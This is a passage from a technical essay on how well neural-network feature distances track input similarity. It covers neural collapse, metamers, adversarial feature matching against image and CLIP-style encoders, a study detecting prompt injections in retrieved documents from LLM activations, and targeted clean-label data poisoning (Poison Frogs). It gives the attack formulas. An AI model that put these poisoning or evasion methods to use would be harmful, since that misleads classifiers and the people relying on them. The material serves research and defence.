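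Researchers disagree about whether the features of new inputs also collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images don't collapse as those of training images do, and describes settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse performance on test images and new tasks. Other work from the same period found that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes. Koromilas and colleagues found that their more fully collapsed networks did better on new tasks, by an average of 5.5% in relative terms. These results are hard to compare because the training methods differ. The features of new inputs matter most to anyone who searches by feature distance, and the evidence of collapse is weaker for them than for the features of training inputs.

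### Why collapse happens

The standard explanation replaces the network with a much simpler problem, the unconstrained-features model. It forgets the feature extractor and lets training place each example's features anywhere it likes. In a common version, training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal L(Wh_i,\, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert h_i\rVert^2\Big),$$

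where $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on long vectors.

The first property is quick to prove. With $W$ fixed at its best value, the part of the formula that contains $h_i$ depends on the example only through its label $y_i$, so two training images of dogs give the same minimization problem. The loss is convex in $h_i$ (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), and adding the squared penalty ensures a single lowest point, so every training image of a dog gets the same features. The even spacing takes more work to prove, but the idea is that with equally many examples per class, nothing in the formula favors placing one pair of classes closer together than another.

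*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) points out that the model can't capture any effect of the inputs on the features, because its formula doesn't include the images. The model predicts the same collapse if someone shuffles the labels at random, so that "dog" covers an arbitrary mixture of dogs, trucks and frogs. The paper cites an earlier random-label experiment as support. But a real extractor has to compute the features from pixels, so one might expect the images to affect them.

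### Proofs that include the inputs

The most general proof so far that includes real inputs largely undercuts the assumption that similar inputs get similar features. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, study networks trained as a whole, with a penalty on the weights. They prove that the best possible weights give nearly collapsed features, and that the collapse gets tighter as the network gets deeper.

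The reason is that residual connections let each block of layers add a small correction to its input. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by $e \approx 2.72$. A single block that computes $(1+x)$ times its input needs $x \approx 1.72$, which gives a squared weight of 2.95. Ten blocks need only $x \approx 0.105$ each, and their squared weights sum to 0.11. With a hundred blocks, the sum is 0.01. In the same way, a deep enough network can move each training example along its own path to any chosen destination while keeping the sum of squared weights almost at zero. The examples' starting positions then hardly matter, and the unconstrained-features model becomes a good approximation.

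For image classifiers, the theorem assumes nothing about the training images except that no two are identical. A deep enough network would still send two nearly identical photographs with different labels to opposite corners. But the theorem describes the best weights, which training may not find. To test this, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on small images and film reviews, and found that collapse increased with depth. For the more common blocks with two linear layers, the proof requires a penalty that weakens as depth increases. If the penalty doesn't weaken this way, collapse fails on some data sets.

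Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, follow the training of a network with one hidden layer. They find a weaker form of collapse, in which the features of each class end up pointing in one direction but their lengths still vary with the input, so only cosine similarity would treat all members of a class as identical. Because ReLU features can't be negative, the class directions end up at right angles. For three classes they might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and subtracting their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), brings back the angle of 120 degrees between them.

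The theorem relies on a strong assumption about the data. The raw values of any two inputs must have positive cosine similarity if the inputs share a class and negative cosine similarity if they don't. Inputs with the same label are therefore already alike before training starts, so the theorem doesn't cover data in which inputs with the same label are dissimilar or inputs with different labels are similar. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the ratio of depth to width governs, to a first approximation, how much collapse builds up across the layers of a linear network, but it also restricts the data. Its calculation requires that swapping any two training inputs leave the table of similarities between them unchanged. Every pair of inputs is then equally similar, so there are no differences in similarity for the features to preserve.

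Another kind of measurement suggests that the shrinking classes don't become simple in every respect. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) recorded which neurons in a layer rise and fall together across the training examples of one class. These correlations link the neurons into a network, one for each class. They split each class at random into two halves, built a network from each half and compared the strengths of the links. If the class were settling into a fixed pattern, the halves should agree more and more.

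In the last hidden layer of a six-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the usual measure of within-class variation fell from 21.3 to 0.034, while the difference between the halves grew 61-fold. On the other three image datasets, the difference grew by factors of 14, 81 and 242. Part of the effect comes from neurons that stop responding to whole classes. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the neurons in that layer never activated for a typical class. Excluding neurons that were inactive for many classes weakened the effect but did not remove it, though on CIFAR-100 too few neurons remained for a reliable answer.

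This doesn't contradict collapse, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Two neurons that vary between 0.500 and 0.501 can be as strongly correlated as two that vary between 0 and 10. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measured the pattern of the remaining variation, which can become more erratic even as its size shrinks to zero. They tested only plain ReLU networks trained with squared error, and they leave open whether collapse or ReLU is responsible.

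### What survives under the labels

If neural collapse held exactly, it would undermine the similarity assumption. All training photographs of dogs would have identical features, so a search for the training images most like a given poodle could not rank other poodles above greyhounds. Dogs would be exactly as far from cats as from trucks. Because the features would record only the label, the input-to-feature and feature-to-input claims would hold only if any two inputs with the same label counted as similar.

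Yang and colleagues tested whether a trained network's features record only the label. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five by pairing largely unrelated ones: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, without giving it the original ten. By the usual measures, its features collapsed into five clusters. If the features recorded only the label, those of airplanes and dogs would be indistinguishable.

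The original classes in each merged pair were easy to tell apart by their features. Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the features of every pair of original classes. Early in training, the features of each original class drew together, and those of the merged pairs joined only later. Even at the end, airplanes were closer to other airplanes than to dogs, and the separation remained after 1,000 epochs.

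To find out how much of the original labelling survived, they tried to rebuild it in three steps:

- They reduced the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close.
- Within each merged class, a standard clustering method divided the points into two groups, which gave ten groups in all.
- They trained a new linear head on the frozen features, with the ten groups as labels, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

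The new head reached more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. (The groups have no names, so the researchers matched them to the original classes in whichever way gave the best score.)

Collapse is compatible with this result because it concerns the spread within a class relative to the distance between classes. Suppose airplanes and dogs are merged into one class, with airplanes at (1, 0.01), dogs at (1, −0.01), and the nearest other merged class 1.7 away. The spread within the merged class is tiny compared with that distance, so the ratio that measures collapse is close to zero. But a nearest-neighbour search depends only on the order of the distances, so for an airplane it would return other airplanes, provided that the scatter among airplanes is smaller than the gap between airplanes and dogs.

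In a second experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes merged into the dataset's 20 official groups of five related classes. In the group "vehicles 1", the features of bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. The features of crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When the researchers merged the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. Features overlapped more between classes that looked alike, which is close to what the input-to-feature claim predicts.

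They also tried the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two and training on the resulting 20 labels. The features first formed ten clusters and later moved towards 20, but the two halves of each original class stayed closer to each other than to the other clusters, so the similarity of the inputs still affected the features even though the labels separated them.

This result is the best evidence that ordinary training preserves some similarity beyond the label, but it has clear limits. Airplanes and dogs are very different, and the method was set to find exactly two groups, so its success doesn't imply that the distances among dogs are meaningful. The effect appeared in the ResNet and DenseNet families of networks but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings. Anyone who wants to use feature distances within a class would have to check them in the particular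 network.

### Where new images land

Yang's features were learned with changed labels, whereas Yousefzadeh trained his 64-feature CIFAR-10 network on the ordinary ones. He measured where the test images lie relative to the network's decision boundaries and to the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all weighted averages of their feature vectors. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

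Every test image lay outside the hull, which is normal for data with many dimensions because a new point almost always exceeds the old ones in some direction. The distance to the hull is more informative. The first test image, a cat, was 0.508 from the hull and 2.546 from the nearest boundary, the one with "bird". Of all test images, 78.3% were closer to the hull than to any boundary. When Yousefzadeh moved each test image's features to the nearest point of the hull, the network's accuracy stayed the same. Moving the pixels in the same way reduced accuracy from over 90% to 33%.

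The nearest point of the hull is a weighted average of particular training images. In feature space, 78% of these images had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space. Features are thus a much better guide to the label than pixels, as one would expect after training on labels. This is only weak evidence that the images resemble each other in any finer way.

The same measurements indicate roughly how many images the feature-to-decision claim covers. For the cat, the region within the feature margin contained 437 training images and 69 test images, all guaranteed to get the same label as the cat. The average over all images was about 297, but for 53% of test images the region contained no other image, so the guarantee held but applied to no other image in the collection.

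The test images that lay closer to a boundary than to the hull tended to be ambiguous. One, which shows a bird between two parallel wires, was 0.37 from a boundary and 2.14 from the hull. When Yousefzadeh erased the wires, the image moved 5.21 in feature space, to a point 1.23 from the nearest boundary and 0.61 from the hull. This move was twice as far as the cat image would have to go to be classified as a "bird", even though a person would see the same bird in both versions. The pair contradicts the input-to-feature claim, and one of its images is a natural photograph. People in earlier psychological studies also had trouble with many of the images that this measure marks as ambiguous.

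Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to change the network's answer, lay even closer to the boundaries. One image's distance fell from 2.494 to 0.0001 after it was altered. Yousefzadeh suggests using this closeness to detect adversarial images. The closeness may partly result from the attacks he used, since a method that looks for the smallest successful change will stop just past the boundary. All these figures come from one small network.

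### Comparison with human judgement

A few studies have asked people directly which images are alike. The best-known early one is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 484,000 judgements. People saw a small patch of an image with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Distance between AlexNet's activations matched their choices about 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for plain pixel distance. People agreed with one another about 74% of the time.

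LPIPS became a standard tool for judging generated and restored images, but it gives only narrow support to the assumption that similar inputs get similar features. It combines activations from several early and middle layers, not the last hidden one. The task also involved blur, noise and similar damage to a single patch, so it did not test similarity between different kinds of objects, such as whether a poodle is more like a greyhound or a cat.

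In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues compared image encoders with people on a task that shows three images and asks for the odd one out. A network answers by finding the two images with the most similar features and picking the third. The researchers collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: three images from one category, two from one category and one from another, and three from different categories. Current image encoders fell well short of people, in particular because their features didn't reflect the broad groupings that people use, such as animals versus man-made objects.

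Evenly spaced class means would produce this weakness, since they would put dogs as far from cats as from trucks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some of the encoders tested, such as DINOv2, were trained without class labels.

The researchers then fitted a simple transformation of one encoder's features to millions of existing odd-one-out judgements. They used the adjusted encoder to generate human-like answers for a much larger set of images, and retrained several other networks on those answers. The retrained networks' answers matched people's more often at all three levels, and their uncertainty was also closer to people's. Their features for images from the same broad category moved closer together. The networks also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unusual images. These gains suggest that the missing structure was useful, and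 that ordinary training had left it out or given it too little weight in the distances between features.

### Paraphrases and translations in language models

A photograph in CIFAR-10 has one right label, but a language model's input, such as "The weather today is", can continue with many different words. For this reason, Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse in language pretraining. The model's last-layer features still correspond to the next token, much as a classifier's correspond to the label.

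An English sentence and its French translation make different next tokens likely, so their scores differ a great deal. The head's matrix $W$ can stretch distances by at most $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, so the sentences' features in the last hidden layer must also be some distance apart, even if the model represents their shared meaning. $W$ also has far more rows than columns, so unless it nearly cancels some combination of features, two texts with almost the same scores must have almost the same features. For example, "She takes her coffee with milk and" and "The cake needs flour, butter and" could have similar features because both are likely to be followed by "sugar".

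Shared meaning is easier to find in the middle layers. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden activations for sentences in different languages. In the middle layers, translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, and the activations were often close to those associated with English words even when the text was Chinese. *Layer by Layer*, by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), found that middle layers usually gave better features than the last one across 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. For paraphrases, then, the input-to-feature claim has better support in the middle of a language model than in its last hidden layer. But comparing translations with unrelated sentences is a weak test, because it doesn't show whether a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, which shares nearly all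 its words.

Apart from Yousefzadeh's adversarial images, all these measurements used ordinary photographs and text, sometimes mildly edited or distorted. The images of which 78.3% lay closer to the hull than to a boundary were the CIFAR-10 test set, and people in the odd-one-out studies judged pictures chosen for them. Such samples are a good guide to what a network will do with more inputs of the same sort, but we can't tell from them how it treats inputs that nobody would come across by accident, such as an image built to have the features of a quite different one.

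## Experiments with inputs built to have misleading features

Researchers test whether unrelated images can have the same features by trying to construct such images. They take two images and change the first by amounts too small to notice, choosing changes that move its features towards those of the second.

### Giving one image the features of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this method. They call the picture they alter the source and the picture they imitate the guide. If $h(x)$ stands for the features of an image $x$, the altered version $x'$ of a source $x$ with guide $g$ is the solution of

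$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert h(x') - h(g)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The subscript ∞ means that no single colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, which was usually 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The search resembles training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. A program works out how each pixel affects the distance to the guide's features, adjusts the pixels to reduce that distance without exceeding the limit, and repeats.

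*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the method as a variation on an earlier attack that aimed only at the network's output. Producing a wrong label is easier than matching the guide's features, because the image only has to land somewhere in the region of feature space with that label, which can be enormous, instead of reaching one particular point.

Suppose a lime ends up on the tomato belt, with features (1, 3), and someone alters its photograph imperceptibly so that the features become (2.9, 1.1). The input-to-feature claim fails because the features have moved by 2.69 although the photograph looks the same. The feature-to-input claim also fails because the new features are only 0.14 from those of a ripe tomato at (3, 1), which looks nothing like a lime. The feature-to-decision claim holds. The ripe tomato has a feature margin of 1.41, which is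 larger than 0.14, so the head must give the lime the same label, "ripe". A head that dependably gives similar features the same label will also dependably mislabel inputs whose features are misleading in this way.

For their main tests, Sabour and colleagues used CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet that also has 4,096 features in its last hidden layer. They drew 100 random pairs of source and guide images. After the alteration, none of the images kept the source's label, and 95 got the guide's. In other networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the altered image got the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

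The researchers also measured distances between features, because the labels alone would not show that the features matched. With the limit at 10, the search removed about 88% of the distance between the source's features and the guide's. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of their class, as did 91% of pairs in a network trained on scenes. In one example the source is a car and the guide is a dog, so looking up training images with features similar to those of the altered car image would return dogs.

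In feature space, the altered images also lay among the guide image's natural neighbours, and in two statistical tests they fitted in about as well as real photographs did. Yousefzadeh's adversarial images, by contrast, lay just past a decision boundary. A test that looks for images close to a boundary would probably miss most of the altered images.

Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but they usually didn't choose the guide's label, so the match in features is largely specific to the network the images were made for. With handwritten digits and other small images, the search sometimes failed unless the changes were large enough to leave visible traces of the guide. It also often failed on the last hidden layer of a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

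Engstrom and colleagues removed the limit on how much the pixels could change. They started with a random test image and altered it to bring its features as close as possible to those of a second image. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the result still tended to look almost identical to the starting image, because a small change was enough to match the features. They argue that if features encoded the high-level content of an image, two images with matching features would also have matching content.

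### Adversarial training

One proposed repair is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal L_\theta$ on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

At each step, the training algorithm searches for the change $\delta$ to the image, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that increases the loss the most. It then adjusts the weights so that the altered image gets the original label $y$. This training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images slightly.

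One reason to expect this to tie features more closely to appearance is that it limits how far a small change can move them. Suppose training succeeds so well that no change of length $\varepsilon$ can move the features by more than $r$. If the guide's features are a distance $D$ away, reaching them takes at least $D/r$ steps of length $\varepsilon$. With $D = 2.83$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 29 steps, so the total change must be more than 28 times as large as the one used in training, and may well be visible. This argument requires the limit to hold at every image along the way, including strange ones that training never covered. Even if it does hold, a large change might not make the image look like the guide, because the image could turn into unrecognizable noise and still have the guide's features.

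Engstrom and colleagues matched features in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found that the resulting image tended to resemble the guide in its main visible content, whichever image the search started from. When they forced the image to stay close to the source, the search could not get near the guide's features. It succeeded only when they allowed a change much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. With changes that large, the method also worked for guides from classes the network had never seen and for searches that started from random noise.

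This is good evidence that adversarial training blocks the easy way to produce a feature match, but weaker evidence for the general claim that inputs with similar features are themselves similar. The resemblance was judged by looking at sample images, with no experiment on human judgement. A failed search also doesn't rule out a misleading image, and a ReLU network of this type can still give different inputs exactly the same features, however it is trained.

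### Metamers

Feature matching starts from a recognisable picture and rewards staying close to it, so it is biased towards finding deceptive pairs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed this bias and asked people what they saw. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound.

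To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations that a photograph produced in one layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image over 24,000 steps until its activations in that layer matched. They kept a metamer only if its match was better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples, and the network gave it the photograph's label. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". Guessing would be right 6% of the time. On ordinary photographs, people were right about 89% of the time or better.

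In most networks, metamers from early layers were fully recognisable, because they were close copies of the photograph. For later layers, the results depended on the network:

| Type of network | Metamers from middle layers | Metamers from the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Recognition declines with depth | Near the 6% expected from guessing |
| Training without labels | Better in some networks | Close to guessing |
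| Training on images with altered textures | No better than ordinary training | No better than ordinary training |
| Adversarial training | Better | Clearly better, but below ordinary photographs |
| Filters that smooth activations before each reduction in size | Much better | Little improvement |

The decline under ordinary training appeared in all ten networks tested. Two speech-recognition networks had the same problem. People had to pick a word from a list of 793. Metamers from late layers mostly sounded like noise to them, but the networks still assigned the right word.

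Metamers test only the claim that inputs with similar features are themselves similar, since nobody compares the features of two inputs that look alike. AlexNet has far fewer features than input values, so the search can match the features while leaving most of the original noise in place, which helps explain why the metamers look noisy. The features may therefore contain plenty of information about a bear and still be shared by images that look like static.

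If leftover noise were the whole explanation, penalising noisy images during the search should help. Feather and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. Recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training, and it stayed far below the level for photographs.

Adversarial training seems to make a network's metamers more recognisable to people for some reason other than the robustness it produces. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of the version with smoothing filters much more often. A network's score on a standard attack test is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people recognise its metamers.

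Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of an ordinarily trained network. The metamers they did recognise were mostly the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of the individual network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. The study matched one image to late layers of several networks, switching between networks every few steps, and could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers. Each network seems to exclude some noise that the others allow.

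People might also have peculiar metamers, in which case having them would not set the networks apart from people. Nobody can currently test this, because making a metamer requires access to all the activations. Feather and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, since changes in the networks' training and design reduced the problem considerably.

### Encoders for images, text and places

Newer image encoders are often transformers trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP, for example, maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space, so a user can classify a photograph by finding the text label whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Here, the features are the encoder's output vector, called an embedding.

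Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, applied feature matching to CLIP and to ImageBind, which extends the shared space to other kinds of data such as sound. They produced pairs of images that looked identical but had very different embeddings, and groups of unrelated images with nearly identical embeddings. The pixel differences were so faint that they multiplied them by 50 to make them visible in print. An unmodified ImageBind put images with similar embeddings in the same class, whatever the images showed. They report the same outcome for every image they tried.

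They explain both effects with a linear approximation. For a small change $\Delta$ to an image $x$,

$$h(x+\Delta)\approx h(x)+J\Delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each pixel affects each feature. There are many directions with $J\Delta = 0$, in which the image changes and the embedding hardly does. In the directions that $J$ stretches most, a tiny change moves the embedding a long way. An encoder can thus be too insensitive and too sensitive at the same image.

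Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari (2026) illustrate the practical effect in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, where they wanted to protect people from software that works out where a photograph was taken. One such system, GeoCLIP, compares a photograph's embedding with the embeddings of many map coordinates and returns the best match. This is the same calculation as a linear head with one row of weights per place.

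On a test set of about 3,000 photographs, GeoCLIP placed 83.82% of the originals within 2,500 km of their true locations. After changes of at most 2 out of 255 to each colour value, that fell to 1.03%. The attack targeted a chosen false location for each photograph, more than 2,500 km from the true one, and GeoCLIP placed 93.43% of the altered photographs within 1 km of that target. It had placed only 14.11% of the originals within 1 km of their true locations.

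This experiment shows the claim that similar inputs get similar features failing in a retrieval system. It doesn't show that a picture of Rome got the embedding of a picture of Lima, because the nearest neighbours are coordinates and the attack targeted the ranking of places rather than an exact match. Attackers may not need access to the system they target. Niccoli and colleagues prepared images on GeoCLIP and tried them on two other systems, Img2Loc and G3, which placed only 27.86% and 19.12% of them, respectively, within 2,500 km of their true locations.

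### Hidden instructions in language models

A token either changes or stays the same, so text has no equivalent of an invisible change to every pixel. Research on language models has mostly used inputs that a reader could recognise as hostile. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a retrieved document contains instructions that compete with the user's own. They compared the last-token activations for these prompts with those for clean prompts in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

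Their method, persistent homology, describes the shape of a cloud of points. It joins any two points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Each cloud contained the activations for 4,096 prompts. In the clouds for prompts with hidden instructions, the points were farther apart and the loops were generally fewer but lasted longer. The pattern was consistent in most models, although the number of loops in the largest model varied from layer to layer.

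A classifier that used only these shape measurements told the two kinds of cloud apart perfectly. This is easier than classifying a single prompt, because each cloud pools thousands of prompts. But in Mistral 7B, a standard linear method also separated single prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy in each of the five layers tested.

These results don't contradict the similarity assumption. A prompt with a second set of instructions differs from a clean one in wording and meaning, so under the input-to-feature claim its features can differ too. A text equivalent of the altered car would look innocent but have the features of an unrelated text. Fay and colleagues didn't look for any such texts.

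### Why such inputs exist

An early explanation for such inputs was that many small changes add up. If a neuron receives 150,528 inputs with a weight of 0.001 each, changing every input by 10 in the right direction changes the neuron's sum by about 1,505. To test whether this accounts for feature matching, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image and ran the same search on it. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance to the guide, so adding up changes in one fixed direction isn't enough to explain the matching. Searches on the real network do better because they can recalculate the direction after every step.

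Two later explanations differ on whether the misleading patterns are meaningful. In both, "feature" means a property of the input that helps predict the label. Such a property is called a "cue" here.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns attackers add to images are real cues that people don't use. For example, a faint texture might occur more often in photographs of dogs than of cats. A network trained to label the photographs correctly will use the texture, and an attacker can mislead it by adding the texture to a photograph of a cat. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images until a network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. A person would see cats labelled "dog". A new network trained only on these images still did far better than chance on ordinary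 photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained cues that also occur in real photographs of dogs.

The other explanation is interference. A network may represent more cues than it has features, which is called superposition. The cues' directions can't all be at right angles, so each cue slightly activates others. Suppose that 100 minor cues each have a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for "dog". Raising each cue by 0.1 adds $100\cdot0.1\cdot0.1 = 1$ along that direction, as much as a full-strength dog cue, even though the image contains no evidence of a dog.

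Gorton and Lewis (2025) defend this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet18, they had evidence only of the effect of adversarial training, which might improve robustness and reduce superposition by separate routes. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict which attacks would work from the arrangement of the cues. Their clearest results also come from artificial data, but tests on a small vision transformer support them.

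The existing experiments don't settle whether adversarial attacks work through interference or through real cues. Interference can explain why an attack on one network works on another, if similar training leads to similar overlaps, but shared cues can explain it too. The relabelling experiment is hard to explain by interference alone, but it doesn't establish that every adversarial image contains a real cue. In a published reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images from which a new network learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Both causes may well operate, in proportions that vary with the attack.

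A better test would keep the training images fixed and use a larger network, so that the same cues overlap less. Interference predicts that attacks would then need larger changes, while the cue explanation predicts little difference as long as the network still uses the same cues. But a larger network may also learn more cues, so researchers would have to measure what it represents. Removing fragile cues from the images instead is an ambiguous test, because having fewer cues also reduces overlap.

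Learned cues and interference may not be needed to explain why features can be matched. Sabour and colleagues repeated their search on CaffeNets with random weights, which had learned no cues. With one kind of random weights, the search removed 88% of the distance to the guide, the same as in the trained network, and with another kind it removed 74%. They suggest that the network's structure is itself an important factor. Learned cues or interference may still be needed to explain why the resulting errors look the way they do and why adversarial training helps.

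### Frequency in ordinary use

A single deceptive pair disproves the claim that nearby features always come from similar inputs. In the networks that Sabour and colleagues tested, the search for such inputs succeeded for almost every random pair of photographs. Anyone who relies on feature distance where others have a reason to deceive has to expect these inputs, including altered images slipped into training data.

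However, a search may find a deceptive image close to every photograph even if such images are very hard to hit by chance. Random noise is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. With 150,528 input values, its typical component along that direction is only about 1/388 of its length. Noise from a cheap camera is therefore very unlikely to resemble a calculated change of the same size. This argument doesn't cover natural coincidences, such as Yousefzadeh's image of a bird between two wires, whose features moved a long way when he erased the wires.

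Estimating how often ordinary inputs have misleading features requires a different experiment. Researchers would draw inputs at random from the intended use, find each one's nearest neighbour by its features, and ask people whether the two are alike. If 3,000 independent checks found no mismatch, the mismatch rate would probably be below one in a thousand for inputs drawn in the same way.

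## The first experiments that poisoned training data through features

An attacker who can't alter the photograph a network will classify may still be able to alter the examples it learns from, which is called data poisoning. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) combined data poisoning with feature matching in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They found that a single training image with misleading features can change a classifier's answer, even when every label in the training data is correct.

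### Correct labels and an untouched test input

Suppose a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but it can send its own to people in the organisation that runs the filter, and some of the retailer's emails may end up in the filter's training data. Images can get into training data even more easily. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that large datasets often come from anonymous sources on the web, so an attacker can put an image online and wait for a program to collect it.

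Attackers who could also choose the labels would not need feature matching. They could add a copy of the competitor's email labelled "spam", and the filter would probably memorise it. But someone else usually assigns the labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects suspicious software, but antivirus programs label it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker works within this restriction and tries to change what the trained model does by adding altered examples whose labels still look correct to a person.

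The attack is also targeted, meaning that it aims to change the answer for one chosen test input and leave all other answers alone. A check of the model's overall accuracy therefore won't reveal it. In the experiments by Sabour and colleagues, the attacker altered the image that the network then misclassified. Here the attacker never touches that image. (Backdoor attacks also tamper with training data, but the attacker has to add a trigger, such as a small patch, to the test input as well.)

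Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the rest of the training data. This is plausible when the feature extractor is public and widely downloaded. Some later evaluations assume a stronger attacker. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also let the attacker know the clean training data and the training method, to measure the worst case.

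Training examples can do harm even when they are correctly labelled. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without a neural network. A program has to learn which numbers between 0 and 1 belong to the positive class, given only that they form a single interval. None actually do, so every training example is negative. The program labels as positive the longest interval that contains no negative example. An attacker who wants 0.42 to be labelled positive adds correctly labelled negatives everywhere except around 0.42, until the gap around it is the longest one left. With plenty of training data the gap is narrow, so the program still labels nearly all numbers correctly.

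A program that chose the smallest possible interval would resist this attack, because it would keep labeling every number negative. The harm therefore depends on how a program labels the points between its training examples, which for a head trained on top of a feature extractor are points in feature space.

### An image with one class's looks and another's features

The target is the test input that the attacker wants misclassified. The base is an innocent example from the class that the attacker wants the target to be assigned to. The attacker alters the base to make the poison, which goes into the training data. With $t$ for the target, $b$ for the base and $h$ for the features, the poison is

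$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \lVert h(x)-h(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's. The second term, weighted by the constant $\beta$, is small when the poison's pixels are close to the base's. The search alternates between a step that moves the features towards the target's and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the base's. This is nearly the same search that Sabour and colleagues used, with the target as the guide and the base as the source, but it uses a penalty instead of a strict limit on how much each pixel may change.

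Suppose the target is a fish and the base is a dog. A person who checks the poison sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". In feature space, however, the poison lies next to the fish. If the two had exactly the same features, no head could label both correctly, and training the head on the poison would have the same effect as training it on the fish with the label "dog".

A program that copies the label of the nearest training example would label the fish a dog once its training set included the poison. A linear head makes the same mistake after retraining. *Poison Frogs* uses frogs as poisons and an airplane as a target. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) explains that in such a case the boundary moves to put the frogs on the frog side, and the airplane ends up there too because it lies among them. Training doesn't prevent this because it rewards correct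 answers only on training examples, and the target isn't one of them.

### The poisoned tomato sorter

In the tomato sorter, the head predicts A ("ripe") when the first feature is larger than the second. The target is a ripe tomato with features (3, 1). The attacker takes a photograph of an unripe tomato and alters it imperceptibly until its features are (3, 1.2). Anyone who looks at the altered photograph will correctly label it B ("unripe").

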